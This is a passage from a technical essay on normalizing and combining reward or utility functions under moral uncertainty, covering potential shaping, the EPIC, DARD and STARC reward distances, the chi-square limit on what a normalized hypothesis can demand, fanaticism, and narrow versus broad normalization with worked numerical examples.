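Reinforcement learning researchers call such uncontrollable variation exogenous. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) points out a different problem with it, which is that random fluctuations in reward make it hard for an agent to tell what its own actions contributed. An earlier paper, *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), analyses the variance of returns and the covariance between their exogenous and controllable parts. Removing the exogenous part would also help with normalization, because without the weather, W's standard deviation over single steps is 0.5, the same as T's.

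Some facts outside the agent's control cannot be subtracted, because they change how much the agent's choices matter. A commenter under *Best utility normalisation method to date* raised the size of the universe. Suppose the difference between choosing well and choosing badly is 1 under average utilitarianism, whatever the size, but under total utilitarianism it is 1 in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one. If the agent thinks a large universe is 1% likely, the expected stakes under total utilitarianism are 10.99, and normalizing makes them equal to those under average utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism then has 91 times the influence of average utilitarianism if the agent learns that the universe is large, and one eleventh if it is small. A reply in the thread suggested normalizing separately for each possible size, but that gives total utilitarianism less weight per life in a large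 universe, where the theory implies that the most is at stake.

Measuring over policies prevents one kind of manipulation. A commenter under *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* worried that someone could rig the weights by adding impossible outcomes to the model, chosen to be extreme under one theory and neutral under another. No policy leads to an impossible outcome, so adding one doesn't change the variance over policies. However, the weights then depend on what the agent can do. If the workshop agent learned to control the weather, W's standard deviation over policies would rise from 0.71 to about 10, and W would lose most of its influence over furniture. The commenter also raised a form of this problem, suggesting that an agent that doesn't yet know which outcomes are possible should arguably settle the weights in advance and keep them.

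### Decisions that rarely come up

In the workshop example, action values and policy values gave the same ratio of weights only because both hypotheses concerned the same everyday choice. An extended version of the example covers a single day and adds a fire alarm that goes off on one day in a hundred. When the alarm sounds, the agent can answer it or keep working and make a table. A third hypothesis, F, assigns a value of 1 to answering the alarm and 0 to everything else.

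In the state where the alarm is sounding, F and T both have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the two actions, so they get equal weight. Normalizing separately in each state is a form of narrow normalization, with weights that change from state to state. To get fixed weights, the agent can average the variance over the states it visits. F's variance is zero 99% of the time, so its standard deviation falls to 0.05, which gives it ten times T's weight. If the spread is measured over policies instead, answering the alarm adds only 0.01 to F's expected total, so F's standard deviation is 0.005 and its weight is 99 times T's.

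For the agent to answer the alarm, F therefore needs 50%, about 9% or just 1% of the credence, if T has the rest. The policy measure gives a hypothesis about rare situations much more power in those situations, because it equalizes influence over the agent's whole life and all of F's influence is concentrated in one place. Whether that is desirable depends on what one wants equal say to mean.

### Potential shaping

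Single-step rewards have a further defect, which would remain even if the agent controlled everything. Two reward functions can agree about every policy and still differ enormously from step to step. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one can add a term of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to every reward without changing which policies are best, where Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. This is *potential shaping*, and engineers use it to give an agent more frequent feedback while it learns. It works because the terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, discounted by γ, subtracts the same amount. Over an unlimited number of steps with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent's choices do not affect the state it starts in.

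Suppose, for example, that an agent chooses at each step whether to be in the left or right room next. The discount factor is 0.9. R₁ gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the right room. R₂ adds potential-based shaping to R₁, with a potential of 0 for the left room and 10 for the right.

| Step | R₁ | Shaping term | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left to right | 1 | 9 | 10 |
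| Right to left | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Right to right | 1 | −1 | 0 |

An agent that starts on the left collects 10 in total under both functions if it moves right and stays there, and 5.26 under both if it alternates between the rooms. For an agent that starts on the right, every policy's total is 10 lower under R₂. The two functions therefore rank all policies the same way. But if the four steps have equal weight, R₁ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and R₂ has one of 7.07, so variance normalization over steps gives R₂ about one fourteenth of the weight it gives R₁.

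That can reverse a decision. Suppose the agent has 90% credence that the right-hand room is better, and 10% credence in a hypothesis that gives 1 for every step ending on the left. If the first hypothesis is written as R₁, the agent goes right. If it is written as R₂, its weight is 0.9/7.07, about 0.13, against 0.2 for the second hypothesis, and the agent goes left.

Shaping does not change the spread of policy values, because it shifts them all by the same constant. Nor does it change the spread of action values within one state, which all fall by Φ(s). It leaves the spread of trajectory totals unchanged only if every trajectory starts in the same state. When the agent starts in either room with equal probability and moves at random, the totals have a standard deviation of 1.15 under R₁ and 5.13 under R₂. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025)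 proves a related result for tasks without a time limit, that shaping preserves the ranking of probability distributions over trajectories if and only if they share a distribution of start states.

### EPIC

An agent that wants to work with single steps can first convert each reward function to a standard form from which shaping has gone, and measure the spread afterwards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a method of this kind called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first stage replaces R with

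C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws. The term R(s, A, S′) averages the rewards for leaving s. Shaping lowers all of those rewards by Φ(s), so subtracting their average cancels the change. The term γR(s′, A, S′) does the same for the potential of s′, and the last term removes a constant.

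In the two-room example, with uniform draws, R₂ averages 5 for leaving the left room, −5 for leaving the right, and 0 overall. The step from left to right becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. Under R₁ the same step becomes 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45, which is also 0.5. The other steps also match, and both functions then have a standard deviation of 0.5.

EPIC's second stage computes the correlation ρ between two converted reward functions over a *coverage distribution* D of steps, then turns it into a distance, √(1 − ρ)/√2. The distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones. Computing a correlation involves dividing each function by its standard deviation, so this stage is variance normalization with D as the reference distribution.

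When mixing hypotheses, an agent could compute each σ from the converted reward function and still add the original functions. Because the conversion is linear and changes a reward function only by shaping and a constant, this ranks policies in the same way as adding the converted functions.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses by optimizing the wrong function. If R_A is right and the agent follows the best policy for R_B, it loses at most

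16K‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of R_A's rewards. K has to be large enough that K·D(s, a, s′) is never below the probability of that step, at any time, under the best policy for either function. If D gives one millionth of its weight to a step that one of these policies is certain to take, K is at least a million. A uniform D keeps K below the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions. With γ = 0.95 the distance is then multiplied by about 1.3 million, as well as by the size of the rewards. The theorem guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it is much too loose to be informative at ordinary distances.

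Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of D matters in a simulated maze where the agent has to get round a wall. They took D from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy and a mixture of the two, and measured the distance from the true reward to four learned ones. Each distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three choices of D, and the order of the four stayed the same. Distances based on trajectory totals were less stable. One learned reward was 22 times as far from the true reward as another when D came from random behaviour, but only 1.5 times as far when D came from the expert.

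A fifth reward function, Mirage, matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The expert never goes there, so Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 under the expert's D, compared with 0.397 under the mixture. The near-zero distance was misleading, because agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst of the learned rewards.

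The test offers only limited reassurance about normalization, because a correlation can stay stable when the standard deviations used to compute it change. In the earlier example of the rare third outcome, replacing a uniform D with the recorded frequencies reduces the distance between the two hypotheses only from 0.87 to 0.72, but it multiplies the relative weight of the rare-outcome hypothesis by about 16.

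### DARD and possible transitions

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its averages include steps that cannot happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward function learned from data has never met such a step, and its value there is close to arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw the next states:

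C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ one that can follow s′. The last term still pairs states that may not be able to follow each other, though they are at least close together.

To show the difference, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward function that is correct (up to shaping) on possible steps and returns random noise on impossible ones. In a task with bouncing balls, its distance from the true reward was 0.642 under EPIC and zero under DARD, and agents trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. In a robot-arm task, a learned reward that produced poor policies was closer to the true reward under EPIC than one that produced good policies, while under DARD the order was correct.

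DARD can also remove variation due to the weather. In the workshop, EPIC leaves W's standard deviation at 5.02 because its averages include sudden jumps between fine and wet. DARD averages only over next states with the same weather, which leaves only the variation due to the furniture, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the weather were drawn afresh each day, however, DARD would leave the weather variation in.

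Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD works poorly where neighbouring steps have nearly the same reward, as in robotics tasks with very short time steps, because it then picks up noise in the reward model. This could be a serious problem for normalization, since dividing by a tiny standard deviation would magnify the noise.

### STARC and the gap between policies

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticize both methods for removing too little. A chancy step might earn 1 whatever happens, or earn 10 with probability one tenth and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is the same, so no policy gains or loses, but the standard deviation is 0 in one case and 3 in the other. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes this kind of difference as well as shaping. One of its standard forms is

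C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the environment's probabilities and V(s) is the expected total from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is the *advantage* of an action: its value minus the average value of what the fixed policy does in that state. The conversion therefore turns single-step rewards into centred action values. It removes the weather from W whether the weather persists or changes at random.

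Skalse and colleagues explain geometrically why conversion removes so much of a reward function. A policy's occupancy distribution records how often each step occurs under that policy, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected total is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so a change in rewards matters only if it changes the totals of different policies by different amounts. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 4,096 numbers, but after conversion it varies in only 96 independent directions. A variance computed over raw steps also includes variation in the directions that conversion removes.

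After the conversion, STARC divides by one of several allowed measures of size. One is max J(π) − min J(π), the gap between the best and the worst policy, which is the range normalization over policies that Armstrong defends. W and T both have a gap of 2 in the workshop, so this measure gives them equal influence over furniture.

For every STARC distance, the worst-case regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. EPIC has no such guarantee, because a reward function can have very large rewards and hardly any difference between its best and worst policies. W is a mild example of this. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same measure of size.

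In larger environments, sampling error can dominate the result. Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a robot-arm reward and a shaped version of it at about 0.9, when it should be zero. Their estimate of the distance to the exact opposite reward was 1.7. They attribute the excess to noise, which can only increase the estimate. Noisy values would inflate an estimate of σ for the same reason, so the hypothesis would get too little weight.

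### From comparing rewards to mixing them

EPIC, DARD and STARC are used to compare reward functions, not to combine them. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as ways to evaluate a learned reward without training a policy on it. Muslimani and colleagues note that EPIC and DARD need a true reward to compare against. An agent uncertain about its values does not have one.

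Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances agree up to constant factors, so the measure of size can be chosen largely for convenience when the aim is to compare reward functions. When utility functions are mixed, however, those constant factors change their weights, as a change in credence would.

Later work has concentrated on making the comparisons practical. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that EPIC's conversion fails to remove all the shaping when the data cover few of the possible steps. Their example has eight states and a reward that is constant apart from random shaping, so the converted reward should always be the same. It is when every step is sampled, but the results have a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the steps are missing and 7.36 when 77% are missing. All of that spread is leftover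 shaping, so an agent that normalized by it would be scaling hypotheses by an artefact of how they were written down. Nyanhongo and colleagues add further terms to reduce the error. They also object that STARC relies on values of whole policies, which take a lot of computation, when comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that computation.

Researchers still use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to check whether fine-tuning brings a vision-language reward model closer to the true reward. But in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies the automated redesign of rewards, the EPIC distance to a reference reward had almost no correlation with the trained agents' scores (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another). One possible reason is that the coverage distribution came from a competent policy, the kind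 of narrow D with which EPIC missed Mirage. Another is that quite different rewards can train equally good agents.

One recent method, *GDPO* (2026), does train models on a mix of rewards. The model produces a group of answers to the same question, and each reward function scores every answer. GDPO subtracts each reward's mean within the group and divides by its standard deviation there before adding the rewards together. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies the method to music, explains that the rewards with the highest variance can otherwise dominate the sum. Each score covers a whole answer, so this is variance normalization over trajectory totals, with weights that express the designer's priorities instead of credences. The reference distribution is the model's own answers to one question, so the exchange rate between two rewards can change with every question.

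## How much a normalized hypothesis can still demand

Two hypotheses with the same variance can still have very different stakes in a given choice, even if the exchange rate between them never changes. Variance is an average over the reference distribution D, so a hypothesis that assigns the same utility to nearly everything in D can have the same variance as any other if it assigns extremely high or low utility to a few outcomes. The agent may then face a choice that involves exactly those outcomes.

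### A single rare event

The simplest case is a hypothesis on which only one thing matters, whether some event occurs. As with the rare third outcome earlier, its utility function is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the event's probability under D. Dividing by this turns the gap of 1 between the two values into a gap of

1/√(q(1 − q)).

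The gap is smallest at q = 0.5, where it is 2. It is about 10 when q is one in a hundred and about 1,000 when q is one in a million.

Suppose an agent has 99.8% credence in a hypothesis on which only event A matters, and 0.2% in one on which only event B matters. Under the reference distribution, A has probability 0.5 and B has probability one in a million. The agent can bring about either event for certain, but not both. Dividing each hypothesis's utilities by their standard deviation gives A a value of 2 and B a value of about 1,000. Weighted by credence, A scores 0.998 × 2 = 1.996 and B scores about 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, so the agent brings about B. If B had a probability of one in a trillion, a credence of about 0.0002% in the second hypothesis would be enough for the agent to choose B.

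In one sense, equal variance is meant to do this. Two random draws from D differ on the rare event 250,000 times less often than on the common one, but when they do, the gap is 500 times as large. Since 500² is 250,000, the average squared gap is the same. The rare-event hypothesis has its influence concentrated in very few choices, which would be fair if the agent faced those choices only as often as D implies. But an agent that can cause the event can face them much more often.

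The same trade-off holds for utility functions of any shape. Setting the variance to 1 doesn't limit how far above the mean an outcome's utility can be, but it does limit how probable such outcomes are under D. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, outcomes with utility at least k above the mean have a total probability of at most 1/(1 + k²), which is about one in a million when k is 1,000.

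### The chi-square limit

How much a hypothesis can gain from a policy depends on how far the policy moves the agent away from D. Let π(x) be the probability of outcome x when the agent follows policy π, and let u have mean μ and variance 1 under D. The policy raises the expected value of u above its mean by

E_π[u] − μ = Σ D(x) · (π(x)/D(x) − 1) · (u(x) − μ).

This is the average, under D, of a product of two quantities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the root mean square of one quantity times the root mean square of the other. For u − μ, the root mean square is the standard deviation, which is 1. Therefore

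E_π[u] − μ ≤ √(Σ D(x)(π(x)/D(x) − 1)²) = √χ²(π‖D).

The sum under the root is the *chi-square divergence* of π from D. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when π gives high probability to outcomes that are rare under D. If π gives any probability to an outcome that has none under D, the divergence is infinite, and normalization doesn't limit the expected utility a hypothesis can assign to π, because the utility of that outcome doesn't affect the variance.

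The single-event hypothesis reaches the limit. Suppose π makes the event certain and leaves the relative probabilities of the outcomes within it unchanged. Then π/D is 1/q for outcomes in which the event occurs and 0 for the rest, so the divergence is

q(1/q − 1)² + (1 − q) = (1 − q)/q.

The utility rises from its mean of q to 1, and dividing that rise by the standard deviation gives (1 − q)/√(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q). No tighter limit is possible without knowing more about u than its variance, because for every policy π that differs from D by a finite divergence, a hypothesis with utility proportional to π/D − 1 reaches the limit.

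With n equally weighted options, picking one for certain has a divergence of n − 1, so the largest possible rise above the mean is √(n − 1). This maximum is 3 for ten options and about 1,000 for a million. A utility function reaches it when one option is excellent and all the others are equally bad.

However, a choice compares two options, and one of them may lie below the mean. The same inequality limits the utility gap between options A and B to √(1/D(A) + 1/D(B)), which is √(2n) when all weights are equal. For ten options, this limit is about 4.5. The function in the earlier table of shapes with one excellent option, one terrible option and eight in the middle reaches it.

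For an agent that acts over many steps, π can be the occupancy distribution and u the reward on a single step. The constant K in the regret bound of Gleave and colleagues limits how much likelier a step can be under the policy than under D, so the divergence is at most K − 1, which gives a rough ceiling. At K = 4,096, the earlier figure for 32 states and 4 actions, a policy can raise the average reward per step by at most 64 standard deviations.

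Chi-square divergence responds to rare outcomes much more strongly than Kullback–Leibler divergence. Making a one-in-a-million event certain gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 14 and a chi-square divergence of 999,999. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a related limit for a proxy reward that correlates with the true one. It favours chi-square penalties because they more strongly discourage behaviour outside the reference distribution.

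Range normalization sets a much simpler limit, since no gap can exceed 1, whatever D and π are. A hypothesis with 0.2% of the credence then adds at most 0.002 to the difference between two options, so it can only overturn choices where the options differ by less than about 0.2% of the range on the other hypotheses taken together. The stakes in an ordinary choice can still fall far below that threshold, as they do in the case of Sophie's lie.

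### Infinite variance

An unbounded utility function has a finite variance only if extreme values become rare quickly enough, as MacAskill and colleagues point out. The earlier example of an option worth 2^k with probability 3/4^k only just fails this test. If 2^k is replaced with 3^k, the example fails more clearly. The mean is still finite, at 9, but each value of k adds 3 × (9/4)^k to the average square, an amount that grows with k.

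If σ is infinite, the weight p/σ is zero, so the hypothesis has no influence even if the agent is 99.9999% sure of it. This violates equal say as clearly as letting a hypothesis with tiny credence dominate.

An agent that estimates σ from a sample will never detect that σ is infinite, because every finite sample has a finite standard deviation. In a typical sample, three quarters of the draws are worth 3, three quarters of the remainder are worth 9, and so on until a single draw is left. The table follows this pattern exactly, and its last column assumes 90% credence in the hypothesis.

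| Number of draws | Largest value | Estimated σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 729 | 28 | 0.032 |
| About 1 million | 177,147 | 219 | 0.0041 |
| About 1 billion | 43 million | 1,662 | 0.00054 |

Suppose the other 10% of the credence is in a hypothesis about an event with probability 0.5. The agent can either bring about that event, which scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, or take an option that is better by 30 on the heavy-tailed hypothesis. The second option scores about 0.97 with a thousand draws but about 0.12 with a million, so the agent's choice changes even though its credences are the same and it has learned nothing about either option.

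The estimate also depends on chance. About 6% of samples of 1,024 draws contain a value of 6,561 or more, and one such value is enough to raise the estimate from 28 to over 200. Two agents with the same hypotheses, credences and D could therefore have exchange rates that differ by a factor of seven.

### Does variance voting escape fanaticism?

*Fanaticism* is letting tiny credences in enormous stakes determine what to choose. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* defines it with two gambles. One gives a modest value v for certain, and the other gives a value V with probability ε and nothing otherwise. A decision rule is fanatical if, however small ε is, some V is large enough to make the second gamble better. Expected value theory is fanatical because it ranks the second gamble higher whenever V exceeds v/ε, and the article argues for accepting this.

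The credence in a hypothesis can serve as ε. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) formally defines fanaticism for this case and proves that the weighted sum without normalization is fanatical at any positive credence.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer normalization as a remedy for fanatical conclusions, such as obeying the near-absolute ban on lying at a credence of one in a million. The remedy depends on the banned act being common under D. If half the options in D involve a lie, the normalized gap is about 2, and the low credence makes it negligible. But if the banned act has a probability of one in ten trillion under D, the gap is about 3.2 million. It then contributes 3.2 to the score, more than a rival hypothesis with a gap of 2 and nearly all the credence.

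Readers argued about the unbounded case in the comments on *Getting on a different train*, a post about whether effective altruism can avoid absurd conclusions. The post builds on an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. If option A is better than B in every respect except utility, and we keep adding utility to B, then either B eventually overtakes A or the weight of each further unit of utility shrinks towards zero. Cowen's argument covers any theory that gives weight to utility and can compare every pair of options. The post also applies it to rules for moral uncertainty, concluding that utilitarianism would eventually swamp the other theories.

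One commenter replied that this was too strong. Variance voting makes no real comparisons between theories and can rank any finite set of options. The commenter also thought it is never fanatical if the agent normalizes over the available options, but accepted that the ranking of two options could then depend on a third. The post's author answered that the method does not extend to unbounded sets of options, and that a rule can avoid fanaticism only if it does not try to compare everything.

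If the reference distribution D is fixed, it seems that a normalized hypothesis can still settle a choice at any nonzero credence. Suppose that on some hypothesis outcomes are worth 2^k and have probability 7/8^k under D, for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. The utility is unbounded, but its standard deviation is only about 1.25. Give this hypothesis a credence of one in a million and the rest to a rival that favors the other option by 2 standard deviations. An outcome with k = 22 is worth about 4.2 million, or 3.4 million standard deviations. Weighted by credence, that is 3.4, which outweighs the rival's 2 even though the outcome's probability under D is about one in 10^19. At any smaller nonzero credence, an outcome with a large enough k would still outweigh the rival.

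The commenter has a better case under narrow normalization. With two equally weighted options on the menu, the gap is 2 on every hypothesis that is not indifferent between them, so adding utility to B changes nothing and credence alone decides. With n options, the gap is at most √(2n), so a hypothesis with a credence of one in a million cannot overrule a rival with a gap of 2 until the menu has about two trillion options. But this is an extreme form of Cowen's second outcome, which the post rejects because it gives up the idea that scale matters.

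Even narrow normalization lets hypotheses with tiny credence determine some choices, though in a different way. In Tarsney's example of the terrible option, the hypotheses on which that option is furthest below the rest lose almost all influence over the choice among the reasonable options. If such a hypothesis holds nearly all the credence, a rival with very little can determine that choice, even though the outweighed hypothesis is the one with enormous stakes.

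If the menu is infinite, the agent cannot weight all options equally and needs a D in which extreme options become rare. If they become rare fast enough, the variance is finite and the fixed-D argument applies. Otherwise the hypothesis gets no weight. The formal arguments for variance do not cover this case, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues assume that each decision has finitely many options, though they allow infinitely many decisions.

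### Possible repairs

MacAskill and colleagues mostly don't try to solve this problem within a theory of moral uncertainty. Their example is Doug, who is almost certain of utilitarianism and can save ten lives by telling a lie. Any credence in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong would rule out the lie. But Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting ten people die is infinitely wrong, so the expected value of each option is undefined. They argue that ordinary gambles with infinite prizes raise the same problem, and that a solution for those gambles will probably work for moral uncertainty too.

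They also suggest treating the absolutist view as only a ranking. An option's score is then the share of D that ranks below it minus the share that ranks above it. This score always lies between −1 and 1, which removes the infinity. However, the book then normalizes these scores by variance. If the banned act has probability q under D, it scores 1 less than every permitted act, and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The normalized gap is therefore 1/√(q(1 − q)), so a ban on a rare act has the same large gap as before.

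Bounding utilities guarantees a finite variance, but it has drawbacks that MacAskill and colleagues describe as severe. The value of an action then depends on facts about the past, and the agent makes bizarre choices near the bound. For example, suppose N lives are worth 1 − e^(−N/10 billion). An agent assured of 300 billion lives would refuse a one-in-ten-trillion risk of losing them all, however many lives it could gain. Bounding also doesn't help with rare events, because the utility function of a single-event hypothesis is already bounded between 0 and 1.

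One way of **trimming extremes** is to leave the most extreme outcomes out when computing σ. In the example with values of 3^k, leaving out the top 0.4% of D gives a stable σ of 9.8. But the omitted outcomes can still occur, and one worth 531,441 lies more than 54,000 standard deviations above the mean. If a utility function varies only on a single event rarer than the cutoff, σ becomes zero.

Alternatively, the agent could trim extreme scores. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proposes discarding the most extreme scores that an option receives and averaging the rest, or trimming until only the median remains. This stops a hypothesis with very little credence from determining a choice through one enormous score, but it also makes the choice less sensitive to stakes. If the rule discards 5% of the credence at each end, a 4% credence that an act would be catastrophic has the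 same effect whether the catastrophe is large or vast. Trimming also requires comparing the levels of scores across hypotheses. Subtracting each function's mean under D could therefore change the decision, although it doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the options.

Using another statistic means choosing between the two problems. The table shows how much credence a hypothesis about a one-in-a-million event needs to prevail over a rival about an event of probability 0.5.

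| Measure of spread | Gap for the rare event | Credence needed | Finite only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | the mean is finite |
| Standard deviation | 1,000 | 0.2% | the variance is finite |
| Fourth root of the mean fourth-power deviation | 32 | 6% | the fourth moment is finite |
| Range | 1 | 50% | utility is bounded |

Moving down the table reduces the influence of rare events but gives no weight to more of the heavy-tailed hypotheses. The absolute deviation of the 3^k values is finite, at 6, but this measure also lets a hypothesis with a credence of two in a million prevail.

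An agent could instead combine two of the measures, dividing each function by its standard deviation or by a tenth of its range, whichever is larger. No gap could then exceed 10, and the rare-event hypothesis would need about 17% of the credence. Each hypothesis would keep its ranking of outcomes and gambles, whereas cutting off scores above 10 would change it. But a tenth is an arbitrary fraction, and unbounded functions would again have no weight. Sophie would also again be forbidden to lie, because the bounds of her utilitarianism are so far apart.

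## Uniform and prior distributions over options

The easiest reference distribution to identify is a uniform one over the options the agent currently faces. Narrow normalization uses this distribution and normalizes again at each decision. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow normalization. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which shares two authors with their book, rejects it and proves that it can make an agent's choices cyclical.

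### Normalizing within each decision

The proof needs only three options and three hypotheses, with credences in parentheses.

| | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, narrow normalization makes the gap between them the same size on every hypothesis, so the agent prefers the option that is better on hypotheses with more total credence. B is better than A on R and T, so the agent prefers B by 0.7 to 0.3. C is better than B on R and S, so the agent prefers C, also by 0.7 to 0.3. A is better than C on S and T, so the agent prefers A by 0.6 to 0.4. These pairwise preferences form a cycle. The other statistics produce the same cycle because they all give the same result for pairs.

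The problem arises in the choice between A and C. C is two units better on R, while A is one unit better on each of S and T. On the table's original scale, C would score 1.1, B 1.0 and A 0.9. Narrow normalization gives the same ranking when all three options are on the menu, because the three functions then have equal variance. So the agent chooses C from the full menu but switches to A if B is removed, even though it would not have chosen B.

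In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* (2014), MacAskill illustrates this kind of inconsistency with a diner who prefers blueberry ice cream to strawberry but switches to strawberry on hearing that there is also chocolate. She would have a reason to spend money finding out whether the restaurant has a flavour that she knows she won't order. In a later experiment by Ecoffet and Lehman with learning agents, the presence of an option that the agent never used changed its choice.

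Circular preferences also seem to make an agent exploitable. The agent would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and then C for A, ending up where it began with less money. MacAskill and colleagues doubt this, citing Arif Ahmed's argument that agents with such preferences can avoid the loss. Gustafsson replies that a very minimal form of backward induction (reasoning from the last choice to the first) defeats Ahmed's argument.

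In Gustafsson's own case, which needs no circle, someone has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. She will then choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a bold one worth 5 on the theory the argument favours and 1 on the other. Narrow normalization makes the difference between the options equally large on both theories, so she follows the more probable theory and takes the bold option. But she can work out beforehand that, on either theory, always taking the bold option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while the safe option is worth 4.

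Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put even more weight on another objection, that narrow normalization cannot represent one decision as mattering more than another under the same hypothesis. Suppose lying is worse than telling the truth by 100 on a Kantian view and better by 1 on utilitarianism. In a later donation decision, one charity is better by 100 on utilitarianism and the other is better by 1 on the Kantian view. With 55% credence in utilitarianism, an agent using narrow normalization follows utilitarianism both times. If the agent used the values above without normalizing them, it would tell the truth and then give to the charity that utilitarianism favors.

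The book's reply is again that theories with no common unit have no true stakes to compare. That is true of any single decision, but each theory's own stakes can still be compared across decisions. The Kantian gap is 100 times larger for the lie than for the donation, the utilitarian gap is 100 times smaller, and neither ratio depends on a unit. Narrow normalization discards these ratios, which the lack of a common unit doesn't seem to justify.

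### Normalizing across decisions

Broad normalization uses one standard deviation for each hypothesis in every decision. In the version that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, its square is the average variance within the decisions d that the agent might face, weighted by their probabilities:

σ_i² = Σ_d P(d) · Var_d(u_i).

If the three pairs in the cycle example are equally likely, this average is 0.5 for all three functions. They then keep their scale from the table, and the agent prefers C to B, B to A and C to A.

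Sepielli suggested normalizing over a single pool of all conceivable options instead. But on many moral views, an option's choice-worthiness depends on what else is available, so the option has no single value to put in the pool. Pooling would also bring back the problem of the weather in the workshop, because if some decisions arise in better times than others, the difference would add to a hypothesis's variance even though nobody can choose between those times.

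MacAskill and colleagues still lean towards the narrow version for two reasons. An agent knows which options are available to it, but has little idea how an option compares with all possible ones. They also think the narrow version can handle theories on which some options are incomparable in a principled way. They add that a reader who finds the inconsistent choices compelling evidence against the narrow version could reasonably prefer the broad one. The broad version seems better, at least if a usable distribution over decisions exists.

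### Counting options equally

Each variance in the formula needs weights on the options within a decision. Equal weights depend on how someone has divided up the options, even though they look neutral. Armstrong's example in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* has two hypotheses, called G and H here, and four policies, two of which are duplicates.

| Policy | Value on G | Value on H |
|---|---|---|
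| a | −1 | −1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| Duplicate of c | 0 | 1 |

With uniform weights over options that include a duplicate of c, the standard deviation is 0.71 for G and 0.83 for H. Without the duplicate, both are 0.82. Suppose the agent has 48% credence in G and 52% in H. Without the duplicate, c scores 0.64 and b scores 0.59, so the agent chooses c. With it, c scores 0.63 and b scores 0.68, so the agent chooses b.

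Removing the duplicate also changes the relative weights under every other statistic except the range. The direction of the change depends on the statistic, since with max-mean normalization the duplicate of c raises H's weight.

MacAskill and colleagues found the same defect in their own method. In their version of the trolley problem, Sophie can save five people by flicking a switch, and it would be bizarre if her decision depended on whether the switch could go left as well as right. They fix this with a measure, which assigns each option a size that is divided when the option is split. In one of their examples, there are four options of equal size and two theories, each with a variance of 54. If one option is split in two, counting all five options equally changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, but giving each half a size of one eighth keeps both variances at 54. In *Will MacAskill on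 normative uncertainty*, MacAskill illustrates the idea by saying that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking it left-handed at three o'clock.

With the measure, splitting an option does no harm once the sizes are fixed, but the sizes still have to be chosen. Someone who had started with five options of equal size, two of them parts of the divided option, would have given that option two fifths of the total instead of a quarter.

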